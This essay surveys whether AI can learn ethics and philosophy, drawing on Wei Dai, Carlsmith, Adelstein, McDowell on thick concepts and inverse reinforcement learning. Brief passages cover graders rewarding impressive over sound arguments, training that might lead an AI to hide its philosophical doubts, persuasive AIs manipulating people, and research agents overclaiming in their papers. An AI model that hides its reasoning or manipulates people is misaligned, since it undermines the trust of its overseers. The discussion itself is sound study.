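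Another argument for recombination is that models and people find different things hard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the foundation's tests, cites a study of 316 people who tried the 400 public evaluation puzzles of the first edition. People and AI systems found different puzzles difficult. The survey infers that the systems rely on surface features instead of abstract reasoning. This is possible, but people see the puzzles as pictures, while language models usually get them as rows of numbers. A pattern that is obvious in a picture may be hard for a model to find in the numbers, even if it reasons well.

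Some failures may also come from unreliability rather than a lack of generality. A model that gets each step of a plan right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step plan without error only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). It would then fail most long problems in new and familiar domains alike. A fair test of generalisation therefore has to compare tasks that differ in novelty but not in length.

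The disagreement also depends on how small the recombined pieces can be. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the foundation let Astra write and run its own programs. Astra wrote one program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. Route-finding programs are so common that the training data surely contained many. Astra presumably recombined familiar methods, but it did so to play a game whose rules it had to discover. Einstein likewise built general relativity with geometry that Riemann had already invented.

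If recombination includes this, an agent limited to recombination could still learn many unfamiliar domains. It would fail in a domain that requires a concept it can't build from those it has. The games don't test such domains, because their designers chose to use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, containment and goals. The invented formalisms in CL-bench come closer, and most of the 2025 models solved fewer than 15% of those tasks. But the context in those tasks defines every new term, so a model that fails has failed to use a concept it was given.

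## Whether skill in science carries over to ethics and philosophy

Experts could list what a correct answer to each CL-bench task had to contain, and every ARC game has a definite win. Most questions in ethics and philosophy have no answer key. Language models have presumably read most of the well-known works of philosophy, so they have plenty of facts and concepts to work with. But if a model reasons badly about what is right, its answer may look just like a good one.

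### How training improves a skill

Developers can train a model in mathematics and programming as they can with coloured-grid puzzles, by rewarding the reasoning behind answers that pass an automatic check. A program can check a proof by confirming that every step follows from earlier ones, and can check software by running it on test cases. After millions of problems, the model has useful habits that nobody had to describe to it.

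Someone might argue that causing severe pain for a trivial benefit is wrong, that factory farming does this, and that factory farming is therefore wrong. A logic program can confirm that the conclusion follows, and biologists and economists can investigate much of the second premise, but no program or instrument can check the first. Training in mathematics and science should therefore help a model with the logic and the facts, but may not improve the model's choice of moral premises.

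Developers can instead ask people to grade moral arguments. Careless grading only slows the training. If graders prefer a sound argument to a merely impressive one 60% of the time, the model still learns to favor sound arguments over many comparisons. But if the impressive argument reads so well that graders prefer the sound one only 45% of the time, the model learns to favor impressive arguments, and more comparisons strengthen that preference.

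### Wei Dai's comparison with badly drawn hands

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, worries that AI will speed up science and technology while leaving philosophy behind. At the time, image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers. Hands were difficult because they take many poses, pictures usually hide part of them, and most hands in the training pictures were tiny. Philosophy has similar problems because it makes up a small share of the training text, and a lot of what people label philosophy is unhelpful.

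Dai expected developers to eventually fix the way image generators draw hands. Almost anyone can spot a bad hand, so developers find out quickly whether a change has helped. They can also take more photographs of hands, and they understand how hands work. In philosophy, people can't easily recognise success, produce more good examples or state the principles of good work. Dai later added that generated hands had become a lot better, as his argument predicts for a skill with quick feedback.

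One commenter pointed out that "no training data" could mean either that good philosophy exists and people can recognise it but have trouble finding and collecting it, or that people can't tell good philosophy from bad. Dai gives some credence to both. A company could solve the first problem by paying good philosophers to sort through the literature, but this would not solve the second.

Dai had earlier suggested, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), that one way to measure a problem's difficulty is by how many rounds of debate would settle it. Pointing out a slip in a calculation can end an argument in one round, whereas philosophical debates seem to go on forever, with a new objection to every reply. Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophy has obviously made some progress, but less than philosophers would like. AI Impacts' *Towards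 the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* attributes the slow progress to the lack of a workable definition of philosophy, which leaves nobody with clear guidelines for judging whether an attempt has succeeded, and calls this the main obstacle to automating philosophy.

Another commenter asked Dai why models couldn't learn philosophy in the usual way, from the literature and from people grading their answers. The commenter also doubted that people would hand power to an AI they knew was bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that his uncertainty about many of these questions left a lot of room for risk. For example, AIs trained to be persuasive might give bad philosophical arguments that people can't resist. The comparison with mathematicians also holds only if people would notice the incompetence, which is the point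 in dispute.

### Whether philosophy is just another science

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) works out what this would mean for AI. If philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, a machine that has mastered those methods can do philosophy. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, rather than breakthroughs by a few geniuses, many copies of an AI can work on it in parallel.

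The essay nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. A reply to the essay raises the question of why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its methods so much less well than those of other sciences. Science has Solomonoff's theory of prediction and mathematics has formal logic, and although both are imperfect, philosophy has nothing similar.

This may give formal theories too much credit. Newton and Einstein didn't have Solomonoff's, but they could check their own theories against observations of planets and starlight. If feedback matters more than a formal method, the important difference is whether results can be checked, and that doesn't neatly separate science from philosophy. A physicist whose theory can't be tested for a century is in much the same position as a philosopher, and anyone can check a contradiction that a philosopher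 finds in a rival's view.

### Two unpublished research questions

AI research combines work that a program can check, such as whether code runs, with work that it can't, such as deciding whether a finding is worth publishing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data it isn't suited to.

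Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had $3,000 for use of the model, additional money for computing, and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

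The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only for practical matters, such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

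Their first ideas were good too, and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this step "a huge leap".

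Each agent could send its draft to a second AI that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made the same objection as Nguyen, that six failed attempts don't show that success is impossible. The agents responded to this criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer.

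So the agents had feedback but didn't use it well. If the AI reviews were accurate, developers could use them to grade attempts in training, which might supply part of what Dai says is missing. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviews were accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Two papers are also very little evidence about how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true chance for each paper, and the two results were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of such experiments. The reviewers' reasons are more informative than the number of acceptances, though the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own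 way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

Factors other than poor judgement could also explain the failures. The agents lost track of instructions during the long runs, and a software fault wiped part of what they were working with 14 times in one run and five times in the other. They had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer, which may have encouraged negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and more capable models have come out since. The experiment is compatible with Dai's view that AI may improve fastest where success is easy to check, but neither question was about ethics or philosophy.

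### Learning philosophy without an answer key

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, he gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even if AIs missed the right answers, they would probably get closer to them than people do.

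His main argument is that people already know things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and wasn't created five minutes ago complete with false memories. They know these things even though evolution never selected for true philosophical beliefs. It selected for general reasoning, which helped people survive and reproduce, and philosophical ability came with it. Developers can aim at philosophical ability much more directly, so he expects them to do better than evolution did.

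Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. A man who assumes that only his own family matters can remove every contradiction from his views and still be badly wrong. The argument from evolution also depends on people being reasonably good at philosophy, and the evidence that they are is largely their own opinion. The argument is stronger for beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as that the past is real, than for questions that careful philosophers still disagree about.

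Another concern is that an AI without feelings may be unable to see why pain is bad, somewhat as Mary couldn't know what red looks like from inside her room. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs can learn people's intuitions from text, and that current models already describe pointless agony as bad. If moral understanding does require consciousness, he suggests building conscious AIs to do the moral thinking.

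He also describes a plan for improving AIs. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the graders' conclusions. Developers use the grades to train a better AI, which grades the next one, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as when someone admires a great philosopher's book that she could not have written.

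Small errors could add up over many rounds. If each generation of graders has a 90% chance of rewarding better reasoning rather than more impressive reasoning, the chance that ten generations in a row will do so is only about 35%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Adelstein admits that an AI might eventually reach a level at which it can no longer recognise work better than its own. Adelstein also accepts that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian (who judges acts by the total well-being they produce) might reason equally well and never agree.

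Grading may be unreliable even at the human level. *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, a 2023 blog post, reports that when the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a version of GPT-3 further trained on his works answered the same questions, experts often couldn't tell which answers were his. The experts were judging whether an answer sounded like Dennett, so the result shows that a model can convincingly imitate a good philosopher, but not that it could have found a mistake in his views. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students in philosophy, but this is based on his impression of their answers, not a graded test.

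He thinks the most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general principles. The developers would then see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and ask that AI about ethics.

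The plan should filter out AIs that reason badly in general. But suppose two of them differ only in whether they think animals' pain matters as much as people's. They will make the same physics predictions and get the same scores, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the agent watching the apple. More physics questions would not help us tell which of them is right about animals. Bentham's Bulldog recognises the general problem and says ethics may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning.

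He therefore also suggests trusting AIs on points where different methods lead to the same answer. Agreement is good evidence if the AIs would otherwise make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same books, they may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Extending ideas to new cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks AIs will need philosophy to apply familiar ideas to unfamiliar situations. Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. But if you read the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, your belief is true and justified, yet most people would say you don't know the time. A philosopher can change the definition or reject that intuition, and keeps adjusting both until they fit. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith compares this process to a machine applying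 what it learned in training to cases unlike its training data.

He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it correct because some questions may have no answer that holds for everyone. Alien scientists would probably arrive at much the same physics as people, but they might extend the idea of honesty in a very different way. If so, an AI can't learn human ethics just by becoming a better scientist. It also has to learn how humans reflect, which varies from person to person.

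Carlsmith separates being capable of such philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of it by default, since an AI that is better than people at everything is better at philosophy too. That is true by definition, so it doesn't show that the first AIs to transform science will also be good at philosophy. Carlsmith accepts that the skill may arrive too late to be useful unless developers work on it deliberately. His position is therefore compatible with Dai's, which is mainly about philosophy lagging behind.

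Carlsmith worries more about disposition. An AI might know exactly how people would extend an idea and still reason differently. Training could make this worse. A thoughtful philosopher is unsure whether doing what people want is always right, so training an AI never to question this might also teach it to avoid or hide some of its philosophical doubts.

He concedes that philosophy, and especially ethics, may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that rely on judgement. Someone who forecasts the next twenty years can practise by forecasting the next six months and checking the results. In ethics, the closest thing to a result is agreement, and people may agree on something false. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truths depend on what people would care about after reflection, an AI could verify them. To some extent it could, by observing what people conclude with more time and information,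 but nobody can observe what they would conclude after a thousand years of careful thought.

Unlike scientific concepts, concepts about values are also needed for judging whether something is fair or good. A physicist can abandon a concept as soon as another one gives better predictions. An AI might likewise drop the concept of a person if it predicted traffic best using only the positions and speeds of cars. It could then no longer consider whether a new road was fair to the people living beside it, and nobody could detect this loss from its forecasts.

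How a situation is described can also settle a moral question before the reasoning starts. If a manager asks an AI about "a quality check on internal messages", it may approve, but it probably won't if it notices that he is reading an employee's private letters to her doctor. Both descriptions are accurate, so the AI needs to notice which features matter, as the robot needed to notice the spoon in the cup.

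Defenders of current methods can reply that once developers turn a weakness like this into a test, they can usually train models to overcome it. Critics can answer that each round of training covers only the cases somebody thought of, and that others keep turning up. The record so far fits both views. Faster progress on tests would not settle the matter either, because an AI could become excellent at handling new facts without improving at extending values to new cases.

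### Mistakes that allow no second try

People usually get complicated new things right only after a few rounds of correction. Early rockets exploded, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Mathematicians can sometimes do without this because they can check every step of a proof before relying on the result. A plan for the real world can't be checked as conclusively. If each of its 20 steps has a 99% chance of working, the whole plan has an 82% chance. But if the planner has overlooked a problem that reduces three of those chances to 70%, the whole plan has only a 29% chance, and rereading it may not reveal the problem.

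People can try again after most moral and philosophical mistakes. They can repeal an unjust law, and those it harms have a strong reason to complain. Carlsmith points out that people constantly get philosophical questions wrong and life continues. He also notes that it doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are bad. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't do such things, then use them to help with the harder philosophical questions.

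The question of what counts as manipulation may need an early answer. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is wrong, but it is much less clear when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. An AI that can predict how a person will react to each possible wording faces this question in every conversation. It can't always ask the person, because the case may be too complicated to explain or there may not be time. It may also foresee that one way of asking will get a yes and another a no. If it manipulates someone by mistake, that person may never complain. Carlsmith considers this urgent because the AIs that help researchers with the remaining questions will already be able to manipulate them.

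## Whether an outsider can apply evaluative concepts

Someone who calls an emotional appeal manipulative both describes and criticises it. Philosophers call concepts of this kind thick. Other examples are cruel, brave and tactful. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate a thing but describe it very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers became interested in thick concepts mainly because they combine description and evaluation, which bears on whether there is a sharp line between facts and values.

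The mixture also makes it hard to say who can learn such concepts. Suppose an anthropologist keeps a neutral record of everything a community's members call tactful, including who spoke, how loudly and what happened next. She doesn't care about tact, or about anything else that matters to them. If she could still learn to apply the word correctly to new cases, an agent could learn a community's value words from a good enough record of past cases without sharing any of the community's values.

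### McDowell's argument

The philosopher John McDowell doubts that an outsider could learn every thick concept this way. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he argued against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. The non-cognitivist R. M. Hare divided the meaning of a word like "kind" into a description of certain qualities and approval of whatever has them. McDowell replied that if the description were a separate part, an outsider could learn it and ignore the approval.

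Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument from four premises:

1. People can apply at least some value words correctly or incorrectly, and don't just vent their feelings with them.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any word that people can apply correctly picks out a neutral pattern, meaning a feature that things have independently of anyone's values.
3. If a word picks out a neutral pattern, an outsider could in principle learn to apply it to new cases.
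4. For at least one of the value words in premise 1, no outsider could learn this, even in principle.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that at least one value word picks out no neutral pattern. By premise 2, if non-cognitivism is true, people can't apply that word correctly or incorrectly. But by premise 1 they can, so non-cognitivism is false.

McDowell had already defended something like premise 1 in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, and that this sensitivity gives her knowledge. She acts as she does because she is aware that the situation calls for it, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts on blind instinct and can only loosely be called courageous.

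McDowell grants that someone could learn a community's word for a virtue without sharing the members' admiration for it. His outsider in premise 4 is an unusual figure who doesn't even try to make sense of that admiration.

### Three interruptions

Suppose that on three evenings Nora cuts off a colleague mid-sentence, in the same tone, and asks their host about the soup. On Monday the colleague was about to joke about divorce, unaware that the host's wife had just left him, so the interruption was tactful. On Tuesday he had begun to tell the table about his mother's death, and the interruption was tactless. On Wednesday he was describing his route to work, and the interruption was a little rude but hardly a matter of tact.

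Recordings of Nora would be almost identical, but the evenings differed in neutral ways, since the separation and the death are facts. Most philosophers accept that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, so two acts can't differ in tact unless they differ in some neutral respect. The outsider might therefore hope to find a rule by adding more facts to her record.

She could try the rule that an interruption is tactful if it spares someone pain. That gets Monday right, but it also covers interrupting a doctor who is about to tell a patient his diagnosis, which isn't tactful. She could make an exception for things the listener needs to hear, but deciding what someone needs to hear is itself a value judgement. Tactful acts can also be near opposites. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay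 and draw attention to oneself.

Shapelessness is the claim that no neutral rule can pick out tactful acts, because they have nothing neutral in common that sets them apart from other acts. Supervenience is compatible with this. It requires some neutral difference between a tactful act on Monday and an act on Tuesday that isn't tactful, but the difference can be another one in the next pair of cases.

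McDowell says only that value words may be shapeless. Roberts notes that he gives no positive argument that they are, as does Väyrynen in *Shapelessness in Context*. The outsider's failed rules don't prove that value words are shapeless either, since her next attempt might succeed.

### Definitions, patterns and predictions

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- No short neutral definition exists: nobody can say in a few neutral words what all and only tactful acts have in common.
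- No neutral pattern exists: tactful acts have no distinguishing neutral feature in common, however long a description one allows.
- No outsider could predict usage: someone who doesn't engage with the members' concerns can't tell which new acts they will call tactful.

If there is no neutral pattern, there is no short neutral definition, because a correct definition would state a pattern. But the lack of a definition doesn't show that there is no pattern. Väyrynen points out that a pattern might be too complex to put into words. It also might not be part of what the word means. For example, someone could believe that all and only intrinsically good things increase utility without thinking that this is what "good" means.

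Premise 4 states the claim about prediction for at least one word. Together with premise 3, it implies that this word has no neutral pattern. Premises 1 and 2 are needed only to turn that result into an objection to non-cognitivism.

Roberts reverses the connection and uses shapelessness to explain why an outsider would fail. That is reasonable for someone with an independent reason to expect the failure. But someone who expects it only because she already believes in shapelessness can't use premise 4 to prove shapelessness. Blomberg thinks the only support for premise 4 is an intuition that Hare did not share. Blomberg still puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare's claim covers every thick concept, while McDowell needs only one exception.

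Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have proposed analyses on which "tactful" could lack a neutral definition but still have a neutral pattern. In an example Roberts models on theirs, an act is tactful if it is good and has certain features, connected with concern for other people's feelings, that would make any act good. The definition doesn't list these features, so anyone applying the word has to judge which features make an act good. But the features form a neutral pattern that an outsider could in principle discover. On this view, she is very unlikely to learn the word, but it is not impossible.

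Roberts also describes a version in which the features form no neutral pattern. This version still analyses "tactful" as goodness plus a rough description, so a concept can be shapeless and still analysable. But the analysis would not help the outsider much, because it contains the word "good" and she doesn't know what the community considers good.

Väyrynen doubts that this is special to values. He quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which include kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. Little thinks that nobody can say what these have in common, or why a painful spinal tap isn't cruel, without using the concept of cruelty. Väyrynen replies that it also seems impossible to specify which things are painful without using the concept of pain, though he doesn't count "painful" as a value word. Even "horse" is hard to define. Since children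 learn "horse" without a definition, the lack of one is poor evidence that an outsider couldn't learn "cruel".

### Attitude and description

Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, accepts that an outsider might never master some thick concepts, but he rejects premise 2 instead. In his view, being consistent about values requires only that "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently", not that there be a neutral pattern. Nora should be able to point to some difference between Monday and Tuesday, but she doesn't need a rule that covers every tactful act.

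Blackburn also shows that an attitude can affect how people use a word even if it is not part of the word's meaning. His example is "fat", said with a sneer. An outsider could easily learn the description. But people who despise fatness might make an exception for the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him so much in other ways. An outsider who had learned only that the targets of the sneer are fat would wrongly expect them to sneer at Pavarotti. So a non-cognitivist can separate the description from the attitude and still agree with McDowell that learning the description is not enough to predict usage.

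According to Blomberg, Blackburn thinks "funny" and "gross" have no neutral pattern but "cruel" and "courageous" do. People usually call someone courageous for overcoming dangers that would daunt others, which gives an outsider a lot of guidance in applying the word. Blackburn also expects most thick concepts to have a pattern because concepts with a pattern are easier to teach.

### Learning from a limited number of examples

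People learn the word "tactful" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts, mostly in agreement with each other. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that this would be inexplicable unless the examples shared a pattern that people could pick up, even if they can't state it.

The pattern need not be a single shared feature. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) illustrates their point with four games. The first and second share F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. The four games need not all have a feature in common, but each has F1, F2 or F3.

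Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that whether a moral word applies depends on facts that can be stated in neutral terms. Suppose we hear that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did so to save a life, and we decide she acted rightly. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first opinion. Each change of mind follows a new neutral fact. If right acts had no pattern that could be described in neutral terms, they say, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

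Tsu collects several replies. Garfield's is that people could learn only a fairly simple pattern, yet nobody has managed to state one even for games. Another is based on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, in which people took longer to identify penguins as birds than they did robins. This suggests that they had learned the features of typical birds rather than one that all birds share. John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people learn rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", which they set aside when they hear that the bird is a penguin.

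Dancy's *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) also denies that learning a moral concept from examples requires the examples to be similar in a way that would support a general moral rule. Blomberg reports that Dancy appealed to research on typical examples and to artificial neural networks, which can learn to classify things without anyone giving them a rule.

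These replies weaken the case for a pattern, but they don't support premise 4. If a network with no concerns of its own could learn "tactful" from neutral descriptions, it would be the successful outsider that premise 4 rules out. One could also say that it had found a neutral pattern, made up of all the descriptions it classifies as tactful. Whether something so disorderly counts as a pattern is partly a matter of definition. Everyone agrees that tactful acts share the trivial feature of being on a complete list of tactful acts.

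McDowell's better answer is that resemblance depends on what the learner finds similar. An outsider might group Nora's interruptions by loudness and timing, while the members group them by how the people at the table would feel. McDowell attributes agreement in the use of words to shared "routes of interest and feeling", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. The examples fit many rules, but people who react alike settle on the same one, much as a shared prior leads people to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

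The argument from limited examples therefore shows at most that the examples are enough for learners who already have the relevant human reactions. A learner without those reactions might need many more examples. She might also find the right pattern sooner by asking the members why they use the word as they do.

### The sympathetic observer

Tsu describes an elderly Chinese man who dances in a colourful costume in front of his aged parents, which people in his community recognise as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone would call them pious. Hearing that the man is playing the child to amuse his parents would presumably help. The foreigner could then guess that singing them a nursery rhyme would also count, while doing the same dance for tourists wouldn't.

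The foreigner has become what the philosopher Bernard Williams called an insightful observer. Williams thought such an observer could anticipate how a community will use a value word without sharing the community's values, but only if she could "grasp imaginatively" the word's "evaluative point". For example, an atheist who understands what believers hold sacred can tell which jokes they will find blasphemous.

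Hare thought even less was necessary. He imagined a hard-bitten man who can recognise the qualities people call kind but doesn't value them. When this man meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that people will call that person kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the qualities are neutral and that an outsider can see the similarity, both of which McDowell disputes. Hare's example is believable, but probably because we imagine a man who knows what other people like about kindness, which McDowell's outsider doesn't know.

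Blomberg also doubts that imaginatively grasping the point of a value is clearly different from accepting it. The atheist seems to grasp the point without accepting the value, since she can reason from the belief that a shrine is sacred and then walk past it without lowering her voice. But she may be drawing on values of her own, such as respect for the dead, so her case doesn't show that someone who had never respected anything could do the same.

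If Williams is right, McDowell's argument applies at most to an outsider who makes no attempt to understand why the members care about what they do. It doesn't show that someone who studies their reasons closely but remains unmoved by them would misuse their words.

### Understanding from the inside

The 2015 Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* sets a more demanding condition, claiming that superintelligent machines could reliably benefit people only if they understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that can be thwarted and experiences that can be distressing. The post gives no argument for this, but the way people use imagination suggests one.

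On Monday, Nora imagined being the host and hearing the joke, and she flinched. She probably didn't consult a rule about interruptions. People can judge new cases this way even if tactful acts have no neutral pattern. But they are using their own reactions as a stand-in for someone else's, so they go wrong when the other person is very different from them. A man who enjoys being teased may expect a shy colleague to enjoy it too, until somebody tells him otherwise.

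Observers can also predict feelings they have never had. A nurse who has never had a migraine can learn that bright light makes one worse, much as people born blind can reason well about colour. But the nurse has had other pains and can imagine a migraine by comparison with them, so her success is weak evidence that an observer with no feelings could do the same.

Chalmers's ideal reasoner could presumably avoid this problem by simulating a whole community and working out what its members would say about any act. It could then predict in principle how they use "tactful", even if tactful acts had no neutral pattern, because it would draw on facts about the speakers as well as the acts. A defender of McDowell could reply that the simulation relies on the members' own sense of tact, so the reasoner would not need to understand tact itself, just as someone using a calculator does not need to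 understand multiplication.

Predicting what people will call tactful also differs from knowing what is tactful, because, as Väyrynen notes, competent speakers can be wrong about what a word applies to. Suppose everyone in a community thinks it tactful never to mention a dead child to the parents, but the parents long to talk about her and find the silence painful. An accurate prediction would be that people will call the silence tactful. But someone who understood that tact is meant to protect feelings could see that the silence is a mistake, perhaps before anyone in the community did. That person might not care about the parents, but would have to recognise that their pain counts against calling the silence tactful.

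## Inferring human values from behaviour and text

An observer might learn to predict what people will call tactful without knowing what they want. Working out people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour is an old problem in philosophy. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who must learn a completely unknown language by watching its speakers and what happens around them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that no translation of such a language is uniquely correct.

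Quine's student Donald Davidson turned this into a problem he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out what the speakers believe as well as what their words mean. In 1974 David Lewis generalised the problem. Given every physical fact about a man called Karl, what does he believe and want, and what do his words mean?

### How beliefs and desires trade off

Suppose Maya walks past one café, where breakfast is worth 3 to her, to reach another that sometimes has cardamom buns. If she thinks there is an 80% chance of buns and a bun is worth 5 to her, the second café has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 = 4. If she thinks the chance is only 40% but a bun is worth 10, the expected value is still 4. She makes the same walk in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the walk alone whether she loves buns but doubts there will be any, or likes them less but is confident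 of finding them.

Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to measure a person's beliefs and desires by studying her choices between bets. Maya could choose between getting a bun if the café has any and getting the same bun if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she switches to the urn once it has more than 40 red balls, she thinks the café has about a 40% chance of having buns. How much she likes the bun doesn't matter, because both bets have the same prize. But the method assumes that she always prefers the better chance of getting what she wants. If she reasons badly about chances, we can't infer her beliefs from her choices in this way.

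Davidson's interpreter also has to assume that people are fairly rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his principle of charity into coherence, which means interpreting speakers as mostly consistent, and correspondence, which means interpreting them as mostly right about their surroundings. If Maya points at a rabbit and uses a word the interpreter has never heard, he should guess that it means something like "rabbit" before guessing that it means "teapot" and she is badly mistaken. Lewis's version of charity also covers desires, and favours crediting Karl with the beliefs and desires that make sense for someone with his history.

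*Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* explains that Davidson's interpreter starts out able to observe the events around speakers and the occasions on which they speak. Davidson also let the interpreter recognise, before knowing what a sentence means, that a speaker holds it true. He did not think anyone could build an interpretation from bare movements and sounds.

The principle of charity narrows the choice of interpretations, but observation can't establish that the principle is right, because the interpreter relies on it to make sense of what he observes. Relying on it is also riskier when the speakers are very unlike him. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might remain, and compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. That comparison is reassuring if the interpretations differ only in scale, but much less so if they give Maya opposite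 desires.

### Planners and rewards

AI researchers study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. Most methods assume that people always choose the best action, or that they usually do but make random mistakes.

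Random mistakes are a poor model of human weakness. Suppose Maya wants to run before work, but every morning she turns off her alarm and goes back to sleep. A common model makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If getting up is worth 2 more to her than sleeping, the model gives her a 12% chance of going back to sleep. The probability of her doing so ten mornings in a row would be less than one in a billion, so a machine using this model would soon conclude that she prefers to sleep.

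Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational people are. Their model has three parts:

- R is the reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1.
- p is the planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. It includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits.
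- π is the policy, the action that the person takes in each situation.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person's policy π if p(R) = π. The machine observes only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it has the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so observing more behaviour would give it no new information.

In the evening, Maya sets the alarm for six, and in the morning she goes back to sleep. The table gives three explanations of this policy.

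| Planner | Reward for what Maya does | Reward for doing otherwise | What a helpful machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Let her set the alarm and sleep |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Stop her setting the alarm and get her out of bed |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed list | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since she wants nothing |

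In the first row, setting the alarm earns 1 and not setting it earns 0, so a planner that picks the highest reward sets it. It picks sleep in the morning for the same reason. The second row reverses both the rewards and the planner, so the behaviour stays the same. The third planner follows a fixed list, setting the alarm in the evening and sleeping in the morning, whatever the rewards are.

Maya's friends would prefer a fourth explanation, that she wants to run, so she sets the alarm, but gives too much weight to comfort when it goes off. A machine acting on this explanation might put her alarm clock on the other side of the room. All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

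For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner like the third, which ignores the reward and produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

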